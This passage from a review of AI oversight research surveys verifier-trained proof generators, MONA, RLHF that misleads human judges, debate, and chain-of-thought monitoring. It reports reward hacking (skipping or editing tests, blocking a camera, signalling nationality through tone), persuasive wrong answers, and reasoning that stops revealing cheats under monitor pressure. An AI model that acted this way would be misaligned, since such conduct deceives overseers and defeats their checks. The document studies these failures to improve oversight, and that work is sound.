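The generator always gets a higher reward for admitting a flaw than for denying it, and a higher one still for fixing it. However, a wrong proof can also get the full reward if the verifier misses the error. As the generator improved, its errors became harder to find, so the verifier had to improve too. The team had the verifier examine each new proof many times and used meta-verification to check the faults it reported. If enough of the critiques with the lowest score held up, the proof was labeled with that score. If no critique found a real fault, the proof was labeled 1. In the last two rounds of training, these automatic labels replaced human ones entirely, and the team reports that they agreed well with mathematicians' judgments in spot checks.

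For the hardest problems, the system kept a pool of 64 proofs, each with 64 critiques, and revised the best ones for up to 16 rounds. Mathematicians then graded the highest-scoring proofs. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human scored 90. The proofs of the problems it fully solved passed all 64 checks. On problems it failed to solve, it usually identified the real gaps in its own work.

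In this case, checkability and capability rose together. That is easier with proofs than with most tasks, because a gap that prevents a reader from checking a proof is also a defect in the proof. The verifier was also not a weak overseer, since the generator started each round from the verifier's weights. When Kirchner and colleagues made their verifier as large as their prover, the prover became accurate but hard to read. Shao and colleagues instructed their generator to write proofs that were easy to follow, but they did not measure whether people could check them more easily. They also had no generator trained without the verifier for comparison, so their results can't show whether training with the verifier reduced the generator's performance.

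Later checkers still make mistakes. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) describes a verifier that also learned from a meta-verifier's grades and accepts a proof only if eight independent checks all approve it. It scored 82.1 out of 100 on a measure that penalizes both accepting bad proofs and rejecting good ones, well ahead of GPT-5.5. As with the conference schedule, extra checks improve soundness but reduce completeness. If a single check has a 30 percent chance of detecting a flaw, at least one of eight independent checks will detect it 94 percent of the time. But a correct proof that passes a single check 95 percent of the time passes all eight only 66 percent of the time. It would need a 98.9 percent chance of passing each check to have a 50 percent chance of passing 64.

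### Approving one action at a time

When an agent carries out a long task, it can learn a plan whose early actions only make sense because of what they lead to. The plan may be brilliant, or it may be *reward hacking*, which earns a high reward in a way the designers would not want. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a training method for cases where the overseer can't tell which it is. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the agent to choose the action with the highest value of

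reward now + expected later rewards,

whereas MONA replaces the later rewards with the overseer's opinion:

reward now + overseer's approval.

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task, made without seeing what happens next. The agent can still follow a long plan, but only if each action in it seems useful to the overseer.

Suppose the opening move of a plan loses 1 point now and leads to 10 points later, while an obvious move gains 3 points now and leads to nothing. Ordinary training compares 9 with 3 and favors the plan. Under MONA, training favors the plan only if the overseer's approval of the opening move exceeds that of the obvious move by more than 4 points. The calculation is the same whether the 10 later points come from real success or from tampering with the score, so an overseer who doesn't see where the move leads will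 block both kinds of plan.

Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three settings, giving both the same rewards in each. In one, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. An automated judge rewarded tests for being valid and correct, but not for covering the problem well. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that all had the same correct output. For example, if the problem is to decide whether a triangle is isosceles, all ten tests could use isosceles triangles, and a program that always answers "true" would pass. With MONA, the model got no credit for writing tests that made the program easier to write. It earned less measured reward than the ordinary model but did better on separate, high-quality tests.

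In another setting, a language model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers had built the data so that nationality predicted the right decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70 percent of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The ordinary model learned to convey nationality through tone. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favorably and an English teacher's identical finances with doubt, and approved or rejected the loan accordingly. It also learned to do this in a run where the researchers had accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, so the penalty was not the cause. The MONA model made about the best decisions possible without nationality, and its decisions did not change when the researchers swapped the applicants' nationalities.

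The last setting was a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. Pushing a box into the hole earned a point, and the episode ended when the camera detected it. An ordinary agent learned to block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole. The MONA agent pushed in one box, as intended. Letting the agent optimize over more steps made the hack more likely.

The method depends on keeping real outcomes out of the approval. In the loan setting, the researchers tried basing approval on the decision a frozen copy of the model made from each rewritten application. The hack came back because the model learned to influence the frozen copy through tone. MONA also does not prevent cheating that takes a single action, such as writing a program that just lists the expected outputs.

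### Good plans that the overseer can't foresee

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the likely drawback of MONA with move 37 of the second game between AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, and the champion Lee Sedol. Expert players at first took the move for a blunder and only later recognized it as brilliant. A human overseer would probably not have approved it, so an agent trained with MONA would be unlikely to learn it. This restriction would have no benefit in Go, where winning is exactly what the designers want, but it might prevent serious harm in tasks where the score can be wrong.

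How much MONA reduces an agent's performance depends on the overseer's foresight. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the true value of the best possible continuation, the agent learns an optimal strategy. If it equals the value of letting an expert take over after the next action, the agent does at least as well as the expert. When they added random errors to the approval in the grid, the agent became less reliable at the intended task and needed to optimize over more steps to do well. But none of the three settings contained a good plan that the overseer could not foresee. The reward lost under MONA came from cheating or from using nationality, so the experiments don't show how many good plans would be lost in practice.

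In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) replaced the perfect approval in the grid with approval from simple models that had learned to predict intended and hacking behavior. In the best run, the agent never hacked, but it did the intended task only 11.9 percent of the time, compared with 99.9 percent for the original agent with perfect approval. This is weak evidence that learned approval makes the agent worse at the task, because Heath trained the agent for 1,536 steps and the original researchers used about a million. The run is also weak evidence that learned approval prevents hacking, because, as Heath points out, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat.

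In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time and recommended closer monitoring first. According to *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, modern agents often hard-code solutions to automated tests or exploit the tests themselves. Reward hacking is already common, but MONA would not prevent the cases that take only a single action.

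### What the overseers ruled out

All four projects excluded incorrect work, but they had different rules for rejecting correct work. Uesato and colleagues told raters to mark a step as a major mistake only if it was false or if the solution could not be reached unless the step was undone. A valid but unusual step should have passed, so their labels mainly excluded faulty derivations.

Lightman and colleagues were stricter, telling their labelers to reject any step that contained a calculation they couldn't easily verify, even if it was correct. This ruled out some correct derivations, but with 1,860 solutions to choose from, another one could often reach the same answer in smaller steps. Under the rubric in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, a proof couldn't get full marks if it relied on a published result without proving it. The generator can usually write a self-contained proof for a competition problem,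 but the same rule would exclude many good proofs in research, where a short argument may rest on a theorem whose proof takes hundreds of pages.

In these cases, the solver could replace the rejected reasoning and still give the same answer or prove the same theorem. MONA rules out the plan itself. If the overseer doesn't see the value of a move like AlphaGo's, the agent has to make a different move, and rewriting the reasoning can't recover the benefit of the original one.

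## Experiments with human and model judges

When a task has no answer key, developers often reward the outputs that a judge approves of. If the judge makes mistakes, this training can teach a model to produce better solutions, better arguments for the same solutions, or worse solutions with more convincing arguments. The approval rate rises in all three cases, so researchers have to measure correctness separately and check whether the answers changed.

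### Training for human approval

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is a common way to train a model for human approval. People rate some of the model's outputs, a reward model learns to predict their ratings, and the developer trains the original model to produce outputs that the reward model rates highly. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF made two models more correct or only more convincing. Both models had about seven billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

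One model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (a little under 4,000 words), then chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it with two reward models, a general one trained on chatbot users' preferences and a task-specific one trained on people's judgments of arguments about similar passages.

The other model wrote Python programs for competition problems. The researchers had too few human ratings to train a reward model for this task, so they watched how people checked programs. People wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The researchers therefore rewarded any program that passed the two simplest official tests for its problem. They counted a program as correct only if it passed all the official tests, an average of 34 per problem.

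The researchers then paid people to judge outputs from before and after training, with a bonus for correct judgments. Thirty-five readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. The table gives the change in approval in percentage points and all other results in percent.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong judgments, before and after | False approvals, before and after |
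|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 | 40.8, 48.2 | 46.7, 70.2 |
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 | 42.9, 58.5 | 41.0, 65.1 |
| Programs | +14.3 | 31.3, 45.7 | 29.6, 47.9 |

Correctness barely improved. The count of false approvals includes only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so it rose because the wrong outputs had become more convincing. Carelessness doesn't explain the rise, since the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests.

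Training had changed the programs themselves. Incorrect programs from the trained model had fewer helper functions and more complicated branching, so the students found them harder to follow and relied more on tests. One program passed all four tests that a student wrote but only 26.8 percent of the official ones. If the student had drawn four official tests at random, the program would have passed them all about one time in 200. The student's tests, like the two simple tests used in training, were probably much easier than the official ones.

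People who approve programs by running a few tests reward programs for passing those tests, whether or not the code is readable. Training for approval produced code that was harder to read, whereas Kirchner and colleagues' checkability training made mathematical solutions easier to judge.

Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness, using the answer key and the full set of official tests. Correctness improved, and false approvals rose much less. On the reading questions, the model gave more right answers but its arguments were often unconvincing, so readers tended to say they were unsure.

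### Problems with the reading experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the training code. It cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens, and by GPT-4o's assessment, 86 to 88 percent of the shortened passages no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model received no passage. Training could therefore do little to improve the answers, but it could still reward arguments that sounded right. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the model answered with the same letter about 98 percent of the time.

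They then gave the full passage to both the model and the general reward model, switched to the newer Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at about 50 percent. When they cut the passage again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. The missing text was a major obstacle to learning the right answers, and the other changes helped prevent reward hacking.

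Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows whether the improved model's remaining errors were unusually convincing. Wen and colleagues told them that limited information was a deliberate part of the design, because real judges often can't check long documents. On that reading, Wen and colleagues' experiment shows what can happen when the training signal can't reflect whether an answer is true, but it is weak evidence that RLHF usually has this effect.

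The programming result has fewer known flaws. The experiment's code cut short about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense programs. Chandna and colleagues did not retrain the programming model, so the size of this effect is unknown.

### Recognizing an error and explaining it

A second model can help a judge by pointing out flaws, but only if it can describe the flaws it detects. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models to summarize one aspect of a text, detect whether a summary contained a flaw, and describe the flaw. Each model learned these tasks together, so it could in principle use the same knowledge for each.

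The researchers compared the three abilities by measuring how much each improved the choice of a summary. The baseline was a single summary. In one method, the model wrote two summaries and the researchers kept the one it rated less likely to be flawed. In another method, the model criticized both summaries, people judged how serious and valid the criticisms were, and the researchers kept the summary with the less serious flaw.

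Choosing summaries by the model's own ratings worked better than choosing them by its criticisms. The model had information about the summaries' quality that it did not put into criticisms people could confirm, and the gap was about the same for larger models. A similar gap appeared on a logic task. The model had to assign true or false to variables so that every clause in a formula held, and a valid criticism had to name a clause that failed. But on addition and multiple-choice reading questions, choosing by criticisms worked better.

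Saunders and colleagues suggest that a model might recognize the writing style of a person whose summaries often contain flaws. Suppose 80 percent of summaries in that style leave out something important. A model that recognizes the style can rate a new summary as probably flawed without finding an omission. A developer could use that rating to choose a better summary, but a reviewer would have nothing specific to check. A developer who counted only flaws the reviewer could confirm would lose the warning.

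The criticisms still helped people. In one test, the researchers asked writers to plant a subtle flaw in each summary, then asked other participants to find as many flaws as they could, with no time limit. The participants found the planted flaw 27 percent of the time on their own and 45 percent of the time with up to eight criticisms from a model. The writers considered about the same share of the participants' criticisms valid, 73 percent without help and 71 percent with it, so the help didn't simply make people accept more false complaints. Even with help, they missed more than half of the planted flaws.

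As models got larger, their summaries became harder to fault, but their ability to criticize their own summaries improved faster. These models had learned only by imitating people, and Saunders and colleagues did not know whether the trend would continue if the writer and the critic were both trained with reinforcement learning.

### Debates over assigned answers

Rewarding a critic for persuading the judge gives it a reason to look for flaws, but also to invent them. In debate, another model can respond to the critic. Researchers often compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for an answer without an opponent. In most of these experiments, the researchers assign the answers, and the consultant argues for the wrong one half the time.

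In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used two-choice questions about short stories. The models could read the story, but the judge saw only their arguments and quotations that software had checked against the text. Both formats were limited to 900 words in total. The table gives the judges' accuracy in percent.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
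|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 48 | 54 | 76 |
| People | 60 | 78 | 88 |

The researchers then made the models more persuasive, mainly by having them write up to 16 versions of each argument and keeping the one most likely to convince a judge. The model judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did. The answers were fixed, so the selection could change only the arguments. The experiment shows that more persuasive presentation can help a judge who hears both sides and mislead a judge who hears only one side.

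A false claim can be as persuasive as a true one when nobody argues against it. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that true and false claims from language models were equally persuasive to people with little confidence in their own view. False claims were less persuasive, relative to true ones, to people who were already confident of the truth. The models were more persuasive than human persuaders, but being right helped them less than it helped the humans.

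Khan and colleagues' judges had no access to the story, so the debaters could help them just by quoting it. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used only model judges and compared debate with consultancy on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and science questions where the judge saw the same information as the debaters. Debate led to more accurate verdicts than consultancy, but on tasks without hidden information it had little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone.

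Kenton and colleagues also looked separately at cases where the assigned answer was the one the model would have chosen itself. In consultancy, judges were about as likely to accept the model's choice when it was wrong as when it was right. In debate, they caught many more of the wrong choices (better soundness) but also rejected somewhat more of the right ones (worse completeness). The researchers did no training, so the judge's verdict did not influence which answer the model chose.

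In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) did train models on a judge's verdicts. They used the same kind of story questions, and the judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo trained on human judgments. Debate training raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points, while consultancy training had no clear effect. The trained debater quoted 96 percent more words from the story than it did before training. Because the researchers assigned the answers, training could change how the model argued but not which answer it defended.

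Their controls show that most of the benefit of debate came from hearing a case for both answers. Judges were right 68 percent of the time with one consultant. Accuracy rose to 72 percent when the researchers combined separate verdicts on consultants for opposite answers, and to 75 percent when the judge read both consultants' arguments together. Debate, in which each side could also reply to the other, reached 77 percent. Verdicts were equally accurate in single-round debates, where neither side could reply.

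### Debates that can change the answer

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model wrote its own program or puzzle solution, and a second model, the critic, decided whether to agree with it. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. In three of the five pairings of debater and judge, adding the critic reduced false approvals by 7.3 to 10 percentage points compared with consultancy, the setup without the critic, and false rejections changed little.

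Debate had no measurable benefit in the other two pairings. There, the critic was about as good as the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the solution much less often once it had a critic's opinion. Adding rebuttals made no measurable difference in any pairing. Elasky and colleagues did not train the models on the verdicts, so the experiment shows which judgments would make a better reward but not how a model would respond to it.

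Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used debate training at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model's judgment replaces a human rating. A model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash solved competition-style mathematics problems, and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged whether its answers were correct. The researchers used the answer key only to measure the results. In the debate version, the model being trained also played a critic arguing that the solution was wrong. If six of the judge's eight votes favored the solution, the solver earned a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

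Without a critic, the solver's accuracy rose to 72.6 percent and then declined, even though its reward kept rising because the judge found the worse solutions more convincing. A developer without an answer key would not know when to stop training. With debate, which adds a critic, accuracy reached 74.7 percent and stayed close to that level for much longer. Training on the answer key itself reached 77.3 percent, so debate closed about 45 percent of the gap between training without a critic and training on the answer key. The debate version also used a learning rate a quarter as large and half of each batch for the critic, so slower training may explain some of the delay before any decline.

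This is the clearest evidence so far that a weak judge's verdicts can improve a model's solutions, although the judge was not very weak. It could solve about two thirds of the problems itself, slightly more than the solver could at the start. When the researchers weakened the judge further, reward hacking appeared sooner, but letting the solver reply to the critic compensated for this.

The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs without a word limit, its criticisms grew much longer and it won on almost every problem, so the judge was rejecting right answers along with wrong ones. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but the researchers acknowledge that such limits can leave a critic too little room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues report that in a similar 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues, accuracy also rose while the critic learned to win with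 spurious criticisms.

### More time, more help and better tools

These human experiments may underestimate what a careful reviewer can do. Kirchner and colleagues gave contractors 45 seconds per solution, and Wen and colleagues gave readers three minutes with a passage that would take about 15 minutes to read at 250 words per minute. Someone with an hour would probably catch many more of the fabricated quotations and missing facts.

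But extra time may not be enough. The students who judged programs could run the code and used about nine of their ten minutes, yet they approved nearly half of the trained model's wrong programs in the comparison. Saunders and colleagues set no time limit, and people working alone still missed almost three quarters of the planted flaws, though their instructions were to read only as much of the text as they needed.

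Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, found that people who chatted with an error-prone model did better than either the model alone or people working unaided. Khan and colleagues' human judges tended to be less confident when they were wrong. If they had left an expert to decide the debates on which they were less than 75 percent confident, they would have kept 65 percent of the questions and been right on 94 percent of those.

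None of these studies tested professional reviewers who had ample time, AI assistance and specialist tools against outputs trained to win their approval. Wen and colleagues disabled copying so that the students could not paste programs into ChatGPT. The false-approval rates therefore shouldn't be applied directly to professional code review.

The programming experiment suggests that more thorough tests would help. The official tests exposed errors that the students' simpler tests missed, and training on the full set produced more correct programs. A professional with a similarly thorough set could catch many of the same errors, as long as it covered more than the tests the model had learned to pass. A research plan or a policy recommendation may have no such tests. More time would then help only if the reviewer could use it to find evidence that the argument left out.

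## Experiments on training pressure and hidden reasoning

A monitor can check a reasoning model's chain of thought for signs of cheating, as well as its finished work. If a developer rewards the model for passing the monitor, the model may cheat less and produce better solutions. But it may instead keep cheating and stop writing about it. In that case, neither the solution nor its explanation improves, and the written reasoning no longer shows what the solution depends on.

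Either change reduces the cheating that a monitor can see:

visible cheating = share of attempts that cheat × share of those cheats that the reasoning reveals

The following percentages are invented.

| | Attempts that cheat | Cheats revealed | Visible cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40 | 95 | 38 |
| After training, if behavior improved | 2 | 95 | 2 |
| After training, if disclosure got worse | 40 | 5 | 2 |

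A developer who sees only the last column can't tell the two outcomes apart without a measure of cheating that doesn't rely on the reasoning. Researchers usually get one by building tasks around a kind of cheating that a program can detect.

### Penalizing what the reasoning reveals

Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, began with a monitor that had no influence on the reward. OpenAI was training what was then its most advanced reasoning model on coding tasks, and a weaker model, GPT-4o, checked its work for reward hacking. Two cheats spread to nearly every task. In one, the agent ended the program before all the tests had run, and in the other it skipped tests. GPT-4o caught 95 percent of these cheats when it could read the agent's reasoning and 60 percent when it saw only the agent's actions and outputs.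 A weak overseer could supervise a stronger model because the stronger model often wrote down what it was about to do. The smaller GPT-4o mini caught only 12 percent, so the overseer could not be too weak.

The researchers then made the monitor's verdict part of the reward for a less advanced agent. The agent had to repair a small codebase so that all its tests passed. It could edit the tests but was instructed not to. The researchers counted an attempt as cheating if the final code passed every test but failed at least one after they undid the agent's changes to the tests. This measure misses other cheats, such as hard-coding the expected results, so it gives a lower bound on cheating.

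When the reward depended only on the tests, the agent cheated more and more as training went on. It was open about this in its reasoning, and halfway through training a GPT-4o monitor caught almost every cheat from the reasoning alone. In a second run, the agent earned the reward only if the tests passed and its reasoning did not trigger the monitor. This agent wrote more honest solutions and cheated less than the first throughout training. But it still cheated at a substantial rate, and the share of its cheats that the monitor caught fell to nearly zero.

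The lower rate of cheating does not make the second agent safer, because a developer could also use the monitor to filter the first agent's work. Suppose one agent cheats on half of its attempts, and the monitor catches 95 percent of those cheats and never flags honest work. About 5 percent of the accepted attempts are then cheats. If another agent cheats on only 30 percent of its attempts but the monitor misses 95 percent of those cheats, about 29 percent of its accepted attempts are cheats.

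Baker and colleagues made this comparison by letting each agent try a problem up to 32 times until the monitor accepted an attempt. Early in training, the agent trained under pressure did better. It produced more honest solutions, and cheats made up no larger a share of its accepted solutions. About a quarter of the way through training, that share began to rise quickly, while the other agent's stayed low. By the middle of training, however, the agent trained only on the tests often failed to produce an acceptable solution in 32 attempts, so the developer would have had no solution to use but would have known that something was wrong.

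A developer could in principle apply light pressure and stop before the turning point, but the researchers could locate that point only because they had a separate test for cheating. Most real tasks have no such test, and the monitor's reports would look good both before and after the turning point. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) therefore advises developers against strong direct pressure on the reasoning of their most capable models and urges "extreme caution" even with light pressure. It argues that the small gain in capability may not be worth losing an effective monitor. Forgoing such gains imposes what Baker and colleagues call a *monitorability tax*. A developer might have to release a slightly less capable model or use more computation on each answer. Developers who want reasoning that is fit to show users can avoid this trade-off by having a separate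 model write a summary.

Hiding was probably easier in this experiment than it would often be in practice. The monitor saw only the reasoning, so it could not detect when the agent edited a test. The cheats were also simple enough for the agent to carry out without written planning. Baker and colleagues think complicated cheats may be much harder to carry out without it, though they expect more capable models to get better at this. *When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows* reproduced the result with open models in two environments, so the effect does not depend on OpenAI's private systems.

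### Penalizing only the output

Scoring only what comes after the chain of thought is an obvious response, but it can fail. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (Drori, Marks and colleagues, 2025) found that a penalty on the output can still remove the matching content from the reasoning, and it identifies two ways this happens.

One way that training on outputs could change the reasoning is through generalization. The same weights produce both, so training a model to leave something out of its outputs may also teach it to leave that out of everything it writes, including its reasoning.

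The other comes from the order of the text. The model writes its reasoning first, and the output depends on that reasoning. Suppose the model uses a leaked answer, and training penalizes any output that mentions the leak. Suppose also that the output mentions the leak 80 percent of the time when the reasoning does, and 10 percent of the time when it doesn't. If the penalty is 1, it averages 0.8 when the reasoning mentions the leak and 0.1 when it doesn't. Training therefore favors reasoning that leaves out the leak, even though nobody scores the reasoning.

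In simplified form, reinforcement learning changes the weights after each attempt by

(task reward − output penalty) × (push toward this reasoning + push toward this output)

Multiplying this out gives four terms, and in one of them the output penalty acts on the reasoning. A method called *reward targeting* deletes that term. The task reward still trains both the reasoning and the output, but the penalty directly trains only the output. The penalty's effects can still generalize to the reasoning through shared weights, so the researchers also tried using one model to write the reasoning and another to write the output, which they call *mind and face*.

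They tested these methods in three settings. In each, they checked the reasoning for the penalized content but never trained on the result.

In the first setting, a model solved a puzzle and submitted its answer by running a checking program. The researchers had randomized the correct answer, so the model could reliably succeed only by reading it in the program's code. In some runs they penalized outputs that mentioned the program, and in others they penalized outputs that mentioned reading its code. The model still submitted the right answer nearly every time, but its reasoning mentioned reading the code less often. When the researchers applied both mitigations together, its reasoning mentioned reading the code again, and the training reward stayed high.

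In another experiment, a model had to factor the derivative of a polynomial, and the researchers penalized outputs that contained the derivative in expanded form. The expanded form also disappeared from the reasoning. The two mitigations together restored most of it at the same training reward. The penalty may have changed the derivation rather than caused the model to hide it, because a model can factor a derivative without expanding it. For example, the product rule leads from (x − 1)²(x + 2) to 3(x − 1)(x + 1) without the expanded form 3x² − 3. Drori and colleagues accept that this setting shows a change in reasoning, not obfuscation.

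The remaining setting used multiple-choice questions with randomized answers and a hint that revealed the answer. When training penalized mentions of the hint in the output, the model mentioned the hint much less in its reasoning but still used it to answer. Either mitigation alone kept the use of the hint visible to a monitor but lowered the training reward. With both, the use of the hint was about as visible as in training without any penalty, but the training reward fell almost to zero.

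According to the paper's abstract, the mitigations improve the balance between task performance and monitorability, which is how accurately a monitor can predict properties such as cheating. They did so in two of the three settings. In all three, the model could complete the task without writing down the penalized content, so the experiments don't show that output penalties also remove reasoning that a model needs to write. The effect can carry over to tasks outside the training set, according to later experiments that Zhou and Tao (2026) cite in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*.

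### When the reward itself is wrong

Developers can try to avoid putting pressure on the reasoning, even by accident, but they can't make every reward match the task they intend. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, tested whether a wrong reward for the output is enough to make the reasoning uninformative. They trained each of three models twice on each of three tasks, once with a reward that matched the instructions and once with one that favored something else. No reward or penalty depended on the reasoning.

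In one task, the model had to answer within a word limit, and the wrong reward went to answers that exceeded it. In another, the model had to score two responses that people had liked equally, and the wrong reward favored a Gemini model's response over a Claude model's. In the last, a programming task, the wrong reward went to programs that passed some tests but failed others. On average, the models trained on the wrong rewards hacked them in 87 percent of attempts. The models trained on the right rewards produced such outputs 5 percent of the time. A monitor that read the reasoning flagged only 18 percent of the hacks.

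In the word-limit task, the reasoning mostly discussed staying within the limit, but some answers were three times as long as the limit allowed. In some of the programming runs, the reasoning shrank to short phrases such as "Output code". A more capable monitor helped only when the reasoning contained evidence, such as a draft of the program. On the scoring task, it caught no more hacks than a weaker one because the reasoning rarely mentioned which company's model had written a response.

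These models had no incentive to hide anything. Yan and Hewitt suggest that the models kept reasoning about the instructions while training changed what they produced. A model that has learned to write long answers may not need to reason about length. "Hidden reasoning" may therefore misdescribe some of these cases, but the problem for a monitor is the same.

In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) also trained models on flawed task rewards, with and without a penalty from a monitor. The programming task rewarded passing two visible tests, and a hidden third test checked whether the program solved the problem generally. In a set of hard mathematics problems, the automatic checker accepted any negative number as well as the right answer. The third task was to translate mathematical statements into Lean, and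 the reward required only valid Lean syntax, so a meaningless statement could earn it.

On the mathematics and Lean tasks, the monitor's accuracy dropped sharply even when the monitor had no effect on the reward. Penalizing reasoning that the monitor judged suspicious made the monitor less accurate on all three tasks, but it also slowed the growth of hacking. On the programming task, hacking declined for about the first 400 of 1,500 training steps, then returned as the reasoning stopped revealing it. The OpenAI experiment showed a similar early benefit and later reversal.

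### Better behavior or worse disclosure

The monitor's score during training can't show when such a reversal has happened. Zhou and Tao trained a model on programming problems with one visible test and counted a program as a hack if it passed that test but failed a hidden one. They used two penalties based on how early in its reasoning the model had settled on its final answer, because the usual hack was a short answer available from the start. They trained with each penalty three times, changing only the random seed, which affects the text the model generates and the starting weights of its trained part.

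At the end of training, the median penalty score was zero in all six runs, but hacks made up 9 to 16 percent of attempts in three runs and 88 to 94 percent in the other three. For one of the penalties, the average score was lower in the run where most attempts were hacks (0.020) than in the two runs where few were (0.127 and 0.154). Six runs are too few to show which penalty works better, but they do show that the same score can accompany very different behavior, even when the developer has changed nothing on purpose.

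Before training, both penalties had passed a test in which they ranked a hack as more suspicious than an honest attempt about three times in four. Another monitor, which read the model's internal activations, had also passed. Its score was near zero from the first recorded step of training, yet at least 95 percent of the final attempts were hacks in every run. The researchers had tested this monitor at the end of the program, but the training code read it after an extra exchange that followed the program, and the near-zero score alone did not reveal the mistake.

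Visible misconduct can also rise while behavior stays the same or improves. Yan and Hewitt had a language model compare high-reward and low-reward outputs from a finished training run and describe what the reward seemed to favor. They then trained the original model again, with that description in the prompt for half of its attempts. The training updates left this description out of the prompt, so the model learned to state the reward's real aim without being told it. The monitor flagged 85 percent of the hacks instead of 18 percent, while the hacking rate fell from 87 to 79 percent. Multiplying these averages suggests that visible hacking rose from roughly 16 percent of attempts to 67 percent. A developer who watched only the monitor would have thought the new model was much worse. The method also caused some false alarms, especially on the scoring task, where the monitor flagged models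 trained on the correct reward.

A developer without a hidden test can send a random sample of work to a stronger check, as Kiyani and colleagues did to guard against confident mistakes by a weak verifier. If 300 random audits find no cheating, a true rate above 1 percent is unlikely, provided that the audits reliably detect cheating. If they do find cheating, the developer can count how many cases the monitor had flagged. This gives separate estimates of how often the model cheats and how often it discloses the cheating, which the monitor's score combines.

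### Rewarding clarity and penalizing admissions

An agent that plans to edit a test can say so clearly and still earn the full reward for clear reasoning, but a penalty for admitting misconduct would punish it for describing the plan honestly. If cheating is also the easiest way to earn the outcome reward, the agent earns the most by cheating and not mentioning it. Zhou and Tao cite earlier work that classifies rewards for reasoning by whether they conflict with the outcome reward in this way. That work found that when the rewards did conflict, the unwanted behavior continued without being mentioned in the reasoning.

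Baker and colleagues call their penalty a form of process supervision, but it differs from Lightman and colleagues' step labels, which a solver could satisfy by reasoning correctly. A monitor for cheating checks whether the text reveals bad intent, so a model can satisfy it by writing less about what it intends.

Rewarding clarity could still hide the real basis for an answer. If that basis is messy or hard to put into words, a tidy account that leaves it out may score higher. Anwar and colleagues show that clear reasoning can be badly incomplete. They had a language model rate the final models' reasoning from 0 to 4 for *legibility* (how well a typical person could follow it) and *coverage* (how completely it explained the path to the answer). Legibility was between 3.9 and 4 in every case. The table gives the coverage scores.

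| Training reward | Programming | Mathematics | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 0.81 | 2.13 | 0.98 |
| Task and monitor penalty | 1.67 | 3.27 | 0.97 |
| Task, monitor penalty and informativeness | 2.60 | 3.33 | 2.47 |

A developer who measured only legibility would have seen almost no difference between these models. Coverage does not measure honesty either. On two of the tasks, the monitor penalty raised coverage but made the monitor less accurate at judging from the reasoning whether the model was hacking.

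The informativeness reward in the last row depends on how much the reasoning helps predict the output. The model makes 16 attempts at each problem, and before scaling the reward for an attempt is

log(probability of its output given its own reasoning) − log(average probability of that output given the reasoning from each of the 16 attempts)

If an output has a probability of 0.9 after its own reasoning and 0.3 on average across the 16, the difference in log probability is log 3, or about 1.1. Reasoning that describes an honest solution does little to predict a hack, so a model that writes such reasoning and then outputs a hack gets little reward. Computing the reward doesn't require labels showing which attempts are hacks.

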